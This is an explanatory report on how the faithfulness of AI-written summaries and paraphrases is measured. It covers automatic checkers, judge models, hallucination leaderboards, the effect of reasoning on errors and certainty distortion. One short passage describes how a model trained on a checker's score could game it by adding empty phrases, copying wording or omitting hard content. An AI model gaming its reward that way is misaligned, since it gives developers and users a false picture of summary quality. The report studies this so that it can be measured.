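A good checker's score should rise when an error is corrected and stay the same when a sentence is only reworded. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with summaries whose errors people had corrected and with harmless rewrites by GPT-4. They compared QuestEval, SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary) and GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

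QuestEval's scores hardly improved after the corrections. For most of the other checkers, appending a random sentence from the source to the faulty summary often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. Adding empty phrases, such as "the document discusses" or a statement that the summary agrees with the document, raised the scores of SummaC and the trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction. In an example the researchers picked for its effect, MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" to the end raised the score to 0.49, just below the pass mark.

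GPT-4o-mini largely ignored such padding, but its own knowledge sometimes influenced its verdicts. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles rewritten to contain a false statement, along with one claim that repeated the falsehood and one that stated the truth. The article supported only the false claim, but GPT-4o-mini scored the true one higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases. The same tendency would make a judge too lenient towards a summary that corrected the vaccine passage's mistake about DNA without saying so.

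Separating true additions from false ones is harder still. Qi and colleagues tested automatic checkers on sorting summaries into those with a true addition, those with a false addition and those with neither. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best method for retrieving evidence raised this only to 0.50.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o edit 711 human-written summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning. The table gives average scores for summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, where the scores were least stable.

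| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Reworded with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The drops for paraphrased summaries are good evidence against AlignScore and SummaC, because an entailment model found contradictions in only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences. The last column is less convincing. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations that cancel out, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but the entailment model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the resulting sentences. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if individual sentences seem to contradict the original. However, one of their examples changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations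 to say that they do not, and a checker should lower its score for that. Ramprasad and Wallace offer fairer examples of rewording with negations, and MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores for those too.

Scores also depend on how much of the source a checker is given. MiniCheck gave the unedited legal summaries an average of 0.47 when it compared each sentence with single sentences from the judgment, and 0.60 when it also had the two neighbouring sentences on each side. In the main experiment, where it had the full document, the average was 0.84. With a pass mark of 0.5, a summary with the average score would fail in the first set-up and pass in the other two.

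### A changed qualifier in a reworded passage

Stable scores are no use if a checker also misses real changes. Kaliutau (2026) tested whether judge models detect a small change in meaning when the text around it changes too. For *Same Change, Different Meaning*, he made one such change in each of 80 English passages. Forty changed how certain or possible something was, 29 changed how often or how widely it applied, and 11 made a figure more precise, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent".

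Each passage then went through three versions of the test:

1. The judge saw the original passage with only the planted change.
2. The judge saw a version in which the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence, which it had to copy exactly.
3. The judge saw the same reworded version, but its prompt also contained a checklist.

With the basic prompt, the judge had to decide whether the candidate preserved the meaning of the source. The checklist required it to check every factual statement, qualification, negation, degree of possibility, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty, even if the gist was the same. Every call included two control texts, one that differed from the source only in its heading and one that contradicted the source.

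Kaliutau ran the test in November 2026 with four models, including the one that had done the rewriting. Every approval of an altered passage was a mistake. The last two columns use only the passages for which a judge gave usable answers in both versions compared.

| Judge | Approved, change alone | Approved, reworded | Approved, with checklist | Rise from rewording (points) | Fall from checklist (points) |
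|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

No judge rejected a reworded passage after approving the same change on its own. One alteration changed "often" to "always" in the source's claim that people often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected this change on its own but approved it in the reworded passage, calling it a "minor" shift that did not affect the overall meaning. With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the same passage.

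The audit has several limits. One model did all the rewriting, one annotator curated the passages, and each judge answered only once per version. Only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for complete answers and correct handling of the controls, but the missing answers could not have reversed any of the results.

A bigger problem is that a review of 24 reworded passages found other possible changes in meaning in 20 of them. These other changes probably don't explain why rewording led to more approvals, since they usually gave the judge another reason to reject the passage. In one passage, though, the next sentence softened the planted "always" by mentioning an exception. The other changes also make the checklist's effect hard to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a passage for one of them without noticing the planted change. The audit also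 included no faithful passages that had been thoroughly reworded, so its results can't show whether a judge with the checklist would reject many good paraphrases.

### Why rare errors produce false alarms

When errors are rare, a judge model's false alarms distort the totals just as annotators' mistaken flags do. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summary sentences, of which 30 are unfaithful, and GPT-5 checks them with the recall and specificity it had on VeriGray. GPT-5 would flag about 21 of the 30 unfaithful sentences (71%) and about 58 of the 970 faithful ones (6%). The reported error rate would be about 8% instead of 3%, and almost three out of four flags would be false.

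| True share of unfaithful sentences | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 3% | 8.0% | 27% |
| 6% | 9.9% | 43% |
| 15% | 15.8% | 68% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 84% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, and only the summaries change. Its 70% precision on VeriGray depended on about one in six of the tested sentences being unfaithful.

With these figures, the judge overstates error rates below about 17% and understates higher ones. If one model errs in 3% of its sentences and another in 6%, the second model's reported rate is only about a quarter higher. Many judges are less accurate than this one. When Zhang and colleagues compared judges with an annotator on 492 sentences, the best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

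### Correcting a reported rate

If we know a checker's recall and specificity, we can correct for its mistakes. Let p be the true share of unfaithful sentences and q the share that the checker flags. The earlier formula for the error rate that annotators report then becomes

q = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving it for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for judge models in general, gives

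p = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the example above, the formula gives (0.0795 + 0.94 − 1) / 0.65, or 3%. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models, with recall and specificity estimated from a human-labelled sample.

The formula fails if recall and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero and the flags carry no information. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula magnifies small errors. With their VeriGray scores, an error of one percentage point in q shifts the corrected rate by about 1.5 points for GPT-5 but by 4.6 for MiniCheck 7B. If the sum is below 1, as it was for GPT-3.5-Turbo on *FaithBench*, the checker does worse than chance and people should not use it.

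The corrected rate can also be negative. We would expect GPT-5 to wrongly flag 6% of a perfect model's sentences, so if it flagged only 5% of a model's sentences, the corrected rate would be −1.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero. A rate set to zero in this way doesn't prove that the model made no errors.

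When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the checker's exact specificity. VeriGray has about 1,500 faithful sentences, which puts GPT-5's specificity at 94%, give or take roughly 1.2 points, even if we treat the sentences as independent. Within that range, if the checker flags 8% of sentences, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give a range 10 percentage points wide, which is far too wide to tell a 3% error rate from a 6% one. They suggest choosing the mix of labelled examples to reduce the uncertainty. For accurate summarisers, this means labelling mostly faithful sentences, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate.

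Finally, the correction assumes that the checker is equally accurate on the labelled sample and on the texts being measured. Godbole and Jia tested this with outputs from six models in RAGTruth. They estimated MiniCheck 7B's accuracy from one model's labelled outputs, corrected the reported rates for the other five and compared the results with the human labels. The table shows the average error in percentage points. It also includes an alternative method that adjusts MiniCheck's pass mark until the total number of flags is right.

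| Material | No correction | Formula | Adjusted pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse for three of the four kinds of material. The results were worst when the labelled sample came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most faithful model. It made too few errors for a proper estimate of the checker's recall, and the average error in the estimates for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose to 65.6 points. Adjusting the pass mark worked better, but it requires a checker that gives a numerical score.

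*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of judge accuracy figures for several models can also distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models each err in 3% of their sentences, but one copies the source's wording and the other paraphrases freely. If the judge's specificity is 96% for the first and 92% for the second, correcting both with the average of 94% gives estimated error rates of about 0% and 6%.

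The safest approach is to have people label some outputs from every model in the comparison. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) comes close. It labelled 540 outputs by hand to refine the judge's prompt and another 108 to test it. It then compared the verdicts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the human labels and chose Kimi K3 as its main judge.

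## Benchmarks that compare models, and what raises or lowers the error rate

Public leaderboards may cover more than a hundred models and add new ones as soon as companies release them, so having people label every model's outputs is rarely practical. The main faithfulness leaderboards instead give every model the same texts and use an automatic checker to judge which outputs are unsupported. The texts, instructions and checkers differ between leaderboards, and a model can rank near the top of one and much lower on another.

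### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for building AI systems that work from documents, has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every model summarises the same texts with the same prompt. The prompt allows only information from the passage, forbids inference and internal knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length.
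2. HHEM, Vectara's checker, scores each summary, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the number of summaries with such a score divided by the number of texts the model summarised. Refusals don't count, but Vectara publishes the share of texts that each model summarised as a separate *answer rate*.

The first version used about 1,000 texts from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. According to Tamber and colleagues, half of them had fewer than about 217 words and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, which leaves little to summarise. The leading models eventually had very similar scores. With 1,000 texts, a model with a true rate of 1% would average about ten flagged summaries, but chance could easily produce between four and sixteen, so the order of the best models was not a reliable guide to which was better.

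In November 2025 Vectara replaced the texts with 7,731 new ones, up to 32,000 tokens long. They cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex. Vectara's examples include a simple article about panic attacks and a complex technical manual that explains which pins determine how a chip starts up.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released as Google's most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. With this many texts, chance accounts for less than one percentage point in either direction, so it doesn't explain why HHEM rates Flash-Lite's summaries higher. The new rates are much higher than the old ones, but Vectara changed the texts, the prompt and the version of HHEM, so the increase doesn't show that models have become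 worse.

How well the rates measure faithfulness depends on how accurate HHEM is. Tamber and colleagues tested the open version, which Vectara used for the old leaderboard, on four collections of human-labelled summaries. When it scored whole summaries, its balanced accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 76.6% and averaged 65.8%. The new leaderboard uses the commercial version, which may be more accurate.

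Vectara also sells access to this checker and a program that corrects hallucinations, and it offers both at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. High hallucination rates help to advertise these products. The texts are private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from verifying the results. In Vectara's favour, several of its researchers co-wrote the paper that reported HHEM's unflattering accuracy figures.

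Leaving refusals out of the hallucination rate can lower it considerably. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 texts and hallucinates in 100 of the summaries, a rate of 10%. If it had declined to summarise 50 of the texts it got wrong, its rate would be 50/950, or 5.3%. Its answer rate would be 95%, still high enough for Vectara's main chart. Declining can be the right response to an unreadable text, and the prompt supplies a sentence for doing so, but readers need to consider the hallucination rate and the answer rate together.

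### FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding

Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, the judge model that is given human-marked errors in other summaries of the same article. Tamber and colleagues tested it on *FaithBench* summaries that most annotators had labelled either clean or clearly wrong. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for o3-mini's best result without the marked examples.

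The FaithJudge leaderboard covers 511 tasks. Models summarise 72 disputed articles from *FaithBench* and 150 articles from RAGTruth, answer 139 questions from supplied passages, and write 150 descriptions of businesses from structured data. The table shows some results from May 2025. The last column combines the results for the two sets of articles.

| Model | Error rate, all tasks | Errors, *FaithBench* articles | Errors, RAGTruth articles | Error rate, all articles |
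|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 18 of 72 | 14 of 150 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 21 of 72 | 10 of 150 | 14.0% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 25 of 72 | 12 of 150 | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% | 32 of 72 | 13 of 150 | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 29 of 72 | 15 of 150 | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 28 of 72 | 22 of 150 | 22.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 37 of 72 | 20 of 150 | 25.7% |
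| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 32 of 72 | 19 of 150 | 23.0% |

The last column is the most relevant for choosing a model to write summaries. Llama 3.1 8B has by far the worst overall rate because FaithJudge flagged 77 of its 150 business descriptions, but on articles it had only one more error than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The disputed articles are also harder than the overall rate suggests. In a later version of the leaderboard, reproduced in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall rate, at 6.26%, but its rate on the *FaithBench* articles is 19.44%, according to a copy kept by the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

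These figures probably overstate error rates in ordinary use. Tamber and colleagues used the disputed *FaithBench* articles and dropped RAGTruth sources for which no earlier model's response contained a marked error. FaithJudge also raises false alarms. In the test against human labels, it flagged 27 of 203 clean summaries, so a model that made no mistakes could still get about ten flags on the 72 *FaithBench* articles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18. But FaithJudge also passed 74 of 396 summaries with clear errors, and it was too lenient towards the weakest models.

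Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard tests responses based on long documents. It combines verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Galileo's hallucination index has used GPT-4o as its only judge.

Tamber and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own outputs by having three models judge their own and one another's responses. The table shows how many of the 511 responses each judge flagged.

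| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses | o3-mini's responses | Llama 4 Maverick's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 6% when it judged itself and 14% when Llama 4 Maverick judged it. Error rates from leaderboards that use different judges therefore can't be compared, even if the leaderboards would rank the models in the same order.

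Using several judges also doesn't supply the information that FaithJudge gets from its marked examples. When Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini the FACTS Grounding prompt, its balanced accuracy was 80.3% on the RAGTruth summaries and 65.2% on all the FaithBench ones, including the borderline cases. With the FaithJudge prompt, these figures rose to 84.9% and 77.6%. The FACTS approach, however, has the advantage of working on any document.

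### Why the rankings differ

FaithJudge and Vectara's original leaderboard each ranked the same ten models, which make 45 pairs. FaithJudge put 6 of those pairs in the opposite order from the ranking based on *FaithBench*'s human labels, and the original leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 22.5 pairs on average, so the original leaderboard was only moderately better than chance by this measure.

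The comparison favours FaithJudge, which was tested on the same articles that people had annotated and was given their annotations of the other nine summaries. HHEM was not given these annotations, and Bao and colleagues had chosen the articles partly because HHEM and other checkers gave conflicting results on them. On ordinary texts, Vectara's ranking could be closer to human judgements.

The leaderboards also treat failures to answer differently. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, while FaithJudge counts invalid responses, such as those that don't meaningfully summarise the article, as hallucinations. A cautious model that often declines would therefore look better on Vectara's leaderboard than on FaithJudge's.

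Vectara's ban on inference may also penalise some capable models, because even a true addition, such as the one about the Masters, breaks the rule. In Ding and colleagues' corpus, GPT-5 tied for the highest share of sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge, so it may lose points this way. Vectara's published results don't separate true additions from false ones, so readers can't tell from them how often this happens.

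### Reasoning

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. This helps greatly in mathematics and programming, but several reasoning models did badly on Vectara's new leaderboard. This is weak evidence that reasoning raises the error rate, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test compares closely related models with and without reasoning.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, provide several such comparisons. They gave 28 models the instruction "Summarize the above conversation" for 1,800 conversations, from short chats to long meetings, and scored the resulting 50,400 summaries in three ways:

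completeness = key facts that the summary conveys / all key facts in the conversation

conciseness = summary sentences that convey a key fact / all summary sentences

faithfulness = summary claims that the conversation supports / all summary claims

Gemini 3 Pro selected the key facts, and people reviewed the selections it later marked as doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the summaries into about 1.1 million claims and checked each one. On 2,625 claims that people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy was 87.1%.

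| Model | Completeness without reasoning | Completeness with reasoning | Faithfulness without reasoning | Faithfulness with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2% | 60.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9% | 56.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3% | 61.7% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 60.1% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 95.7% |

Reasoning raised completeness by 4 to 12 percentage points and never improved faithfulness. The small fall in Qwen3-235B's faithfulness means that its share of unsupported claims rose by about 30%, from 4.7% to 6.1%. The changes for the two smaller Qwen models are too slight to mean much on their own. Reasoning may not be the direct cause of the extra errors, because a summary that covers more of a conversation has to include details that are harder to get right, which a shorter summary can avoid.

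Longer reasoning did not reliably improve faithfulness either. GPT-5-nano wrote the most reasoning text of any model, yet the conversations supported only 93.1% of its claims, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5-mini. Some models also seemed to match the length of their reasoning poorly to the difficulty of the task. GLM-4.6, for example, wrote more reasoning about simple conversations than about complicated ones.

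*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) at first seems to contradict these results. It compared the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, on 100 documents from each of eight collections. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness on both automatic checkers, SummaC and AlignScore. Human raters gave its summaries 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 3.98 for those GPT-4.1 wrote with an extra step to extract important sentences.

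However, GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and differs from it in more than reasoning. The reasoning models also stayed relatively close to the source's wording, which makes it easier to score well on AlignScore and SummaC. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, AlignScore fell on all three collections they tested. SummaC fell less sharply, and the summaries became no more similar to human-written ones. GPT-5 can therefore be more faithful than older models and still become less faithful when it reasons for longer.

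A similar test with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave mixed results. The table shows its average scores for summaries of scientific papers at different limits on reasoning tokens.

| Limit on reasoning | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 256 tokens | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Summaries written with the longest reasoning scored worst on AlignScore and best on SummaC. The study of GPT-5 at different settings relies on the same two checkers, so it is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Zhou and colleagues' paired comparisons are more convincing because they cover several model families and use a checker that the researchers tested against human labels on the same kind of text.

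Yuan and Zhang also tried eight ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to reason or work in stages. Several of these made summaries more similar to human-written ones in wording or meaning, but a plain request for a summary scored higher than most of them on AlignScore. In one example, working in stages introduced an error. A how-to article recommends cutting vegetables into pieces of 2 to 3 inches for cooking and says that pieces for eating raw can be a little longer. When GPT-4.1 summarised the article in sections and then combined these summaries, the final summary gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all pieces. The summary from the plain prompt kept the distinction between raw and cooked vegetables, although it partly garbled the rule.

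### Longer sources and later sentences

When Vectara sorted its new texts into ten groups by length, hallucination rates were generally higher for longer texts. They were also consistently higher for complex texts than for simple ones. Part of the effect of length may arise because the rate counts whole summaries, and a longer summary has more sentences that could be wrong. Vectara's prompt allows a 40-word summary of a 200-word article and a 2,000-word summary of a 10,000-word report.

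Zhou and colleagues count claims instead of summaries, and their figures show a different pattern. The last two columns are averages of all 28 models' published scores.

| Type of conversation | Average length in tokens | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 73% | 91.8% |
| Customer service | 266 | 78% | 94.8% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 71% | 95.4% |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 52% | 95.7% |
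| Meetings | 10,261 | 44% | 96.7% |
| Screenplays | 12,868 | 42% | 94.2% |

The shortest conversations produced the highest share of unsupported claims, and all but two of the models had their best or joint best faithfulness score on meetings. In long conversations, completeness suffers most. On average, the models left out more than half of the key facts in meetings and screenplays.

The type of conversation probably explains much of this. In a chat between friends, a summariser often has to guess at relationships and reasons, as GPT-4 did when it called Johnny "their son". Speakers at a council meeting usually state who they are and what they are proposing. The table therefore doesn't prove that length is harmless. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing longer and shorter texts of the same kind.

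Results on screenplays suggest that length or complexity is a greater problem for small models. GPT-5's faithfulness was 97.1% on screenplays, better than its overall average, while two small models, GPT-5-nano and GLM-Z1-9B, scored 90.9% and 85.7%. These screenplays have 19 speakers on average, which gives a weak model many chances to attribute a remark or an action to the wrong person.

Averages like these also don't show where errors occur. Earlier studies found that unsupported content tends to appear towards the end of long outputs, while Ramnath and colleagues found that summaries most often skipped turns from the middle of a conversation. A reader who can check only part of a long summary should therefore include its last few sentences, and look in the middle of the source for important points the summary left out.

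### Rewarding supported output

Developers can also use a checker that scores summaries to make those summaries better. The simplest way, which requires no training, is to have the model write several summaries and a judge pick the best one. Yuan and Zhang tested a version of this with GPT-4.1. The judge scored each draft for qualities including faithfulness, coverage and fluency, and the draft with the highest total became the final summary.

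This method produced some of the summaries most similar to human-written ones, but it did not improve faithfulness, probably because judges often miss differences in faithfulness between good drafts. In a separate comparison of five systems, an automatic judge gave all of them between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, while human ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge scored the extraction method slightly above GPT-5, although people rated GPT-5 much higher. If every draft scores nearly full marks for faithfulness, the choice between them depends on fluency and coverage.

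Developers can also train the model itself to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Google used an entailment score in this way to train RewriteLM. Such training can make a model more faithful only to the extent that the score reflects faithfulness. Ramprasad and Wallace found that empty phrases can raise some checkers' scores, so a model trained on such a score could learn to add them. It could also learn to copy the source's wording or leave out anything difficult.

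A higher score from the checker used in training is therefore poor evidence that a method works. A developer should test the trained model with a different checker, and preferably with human readers, and measure how much of the source its summaries still cover.

### Faithfulness and coverage

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little or by copying the source. "The council closed a bridge" is a faithful summary of the notice about Mill Lane, but it's useless to anyone who needs to cross the river. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model that repeated some or all of an article would technically avoid hallucinations. They still consider their leaderboard useful because models that write real summaries continue to make errors.

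Vectara's 20% limit rules out copying a whole article, but a model could still copy a few sentences. Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps identify models that write very little. But length is only a rough guide to content, since a long summary can be full of trivial details.

Counting the share of summaries that contain an error gives a further advantage to models that write short ones. Suppose each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, whichever model writes it. A summary with 7 claims would contain an error 3.4% of the time, and one with 21 claims 10% of the time. This gap is about as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 on Vectara's leaderboard. HHEM tends to give a long summary a high score if most of it is correct, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could still change the ranking.

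Benchmarks can address this problem by measuring coverage as well. These are some of Zhou and colleagues' overall results:

| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.5% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 81.7% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 76.1% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 83.9% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 75.0% | 96.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 42.2% | 72.4% | 93.3% |

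GPT-4o-mini ranks fourth out of 28 for faithfulness but 26th for completeness. Its summaries leave out half of the key facts, yet a leaderboard that measured only faithfulness would rank it above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ranks first on Vectara's new leaderboard, is slightly less faithful than GPT-5 on this benchmark and conveys far fewer of the key facts. The two benchmarks use different texts and prompts, but we would expect this reversal if Flash-Lite's low error rate on Vectara's leaderboard came partly from making fewer claims.

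The table also shows that models can cover more without being less faithful. GPT-5 is the best of the 28 on both measures, and GLM-4-9B is poor on both. The trade-off appears mainly when the same model works in a different way, such as by reasoning before it answers. When Qwen3-235B did this, its summaries conveyed nine more of every hundred key facts, but the share of unsupported claims rose by 1.4 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for someone catching up on a missed meeting, but probably not for a medical record, where a reader may act on a single invented detail.

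Completeness scores mostly measure agreement with one model about what is important, because Gemini 3 Pro alone approved about 94% of the key facts and people decided only on the rest. The prompt also set no limit on length, so a model can raise its completeness by writing more. For meetings, GPT-5's summaries conveyed 80.7% of the key facts, far more than any other model's, but only 63.6% of their sentences contained a key fact. Yuan and Zhang's human raters similarly rated GPT-5 highest of five systems for faithfulness and completeness, but lowest for conciseness.

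## Experiments on paraphrase: certainty, meaning and repeated rewriting

A strict paraphrase must preserve both what the author claims and how sure the author is. Writers use phrases such as "may", "suggests" and "is consistent with" to show how strong the evidence is. A rewrite can lose these phrases while keeping every name, number and event. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a change *certainty distortion* and measure how often language models cause it.

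### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source x_o and a model's rewrite x_M, the change is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs for which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues also report rises and falls separately.

The source texts were 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences sounded uncertain and half certain. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the X-ray sentences in simple language for patients.

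Nobody can read c(x) directly off a text, so a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the two versions without knowing which was the original. In one pair, a radiologist had written "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size", meaning that the outline of the heart seems to be at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size." The judge handled each pair as follows:

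1. It received the sentences as Text A and Text B and reasoned about the words that express certainty in each. Here "appears" is a hedge, and the rewrite has "is" instead.
2. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. It answered again with the sentences in the opposite order, because judges can favour a position.
4. A program converted the answers into a score from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain). If the answers agreed on the direction but not the strength, the milder one counted. If they disagreed on the direction, the pair counted as unchanged.

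The sentence about the heart scored +2. The rewrite also lost the detail that the heart is at the top of the normal range, a loss that a certainty score doesn't measure.

To validate the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, meaning they disagreed about three-quarters as much as expected by chance. The judge still matched the consensus better than a typical annotator did. Its rank correlation with the annotators' average was 0.47, while individual annotators had a mean correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. All the pairs came from the scientific tasks, so the test didn't measure how well the judge handles X-ray sentences.

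Belem and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the judge's prompt on findings whose certainty they had deliberately changed. It detected 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But among 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported a rise in 9 and a fall in 4. If the final judge raises false alarms at the same rate, the formula for correcting a checker's reported rate would lower the reported rate of 37.5% to about 30% and that of 64% to about 62%. A reported rate of 13% or less could consist entirely of false alarms.

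### Changes after one rewrite

The table shows the share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source. The last two columns give the ratio of rises in certainty to falls for each kind of text, with both tasks combined.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified | Rises per fall, findings | Rises per fall, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
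| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. To test whether this was only because tentative sentences leave more room for certainty to rise, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones, so the difference in room for change doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

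Claims tended to become stronger in news style. One source began "These studies provide evidence that", which Claude replaced with "Scientists have discovered that", while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. Journalists also strengthen claims, though apparently less often. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of the news sentences they had written about these findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other aims and may have had more information.

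Cutting hedges shortens a sentence, so some of the rises in certainty could be a side effect of shortening. Shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty, but several models still raised it in about half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the source's length.

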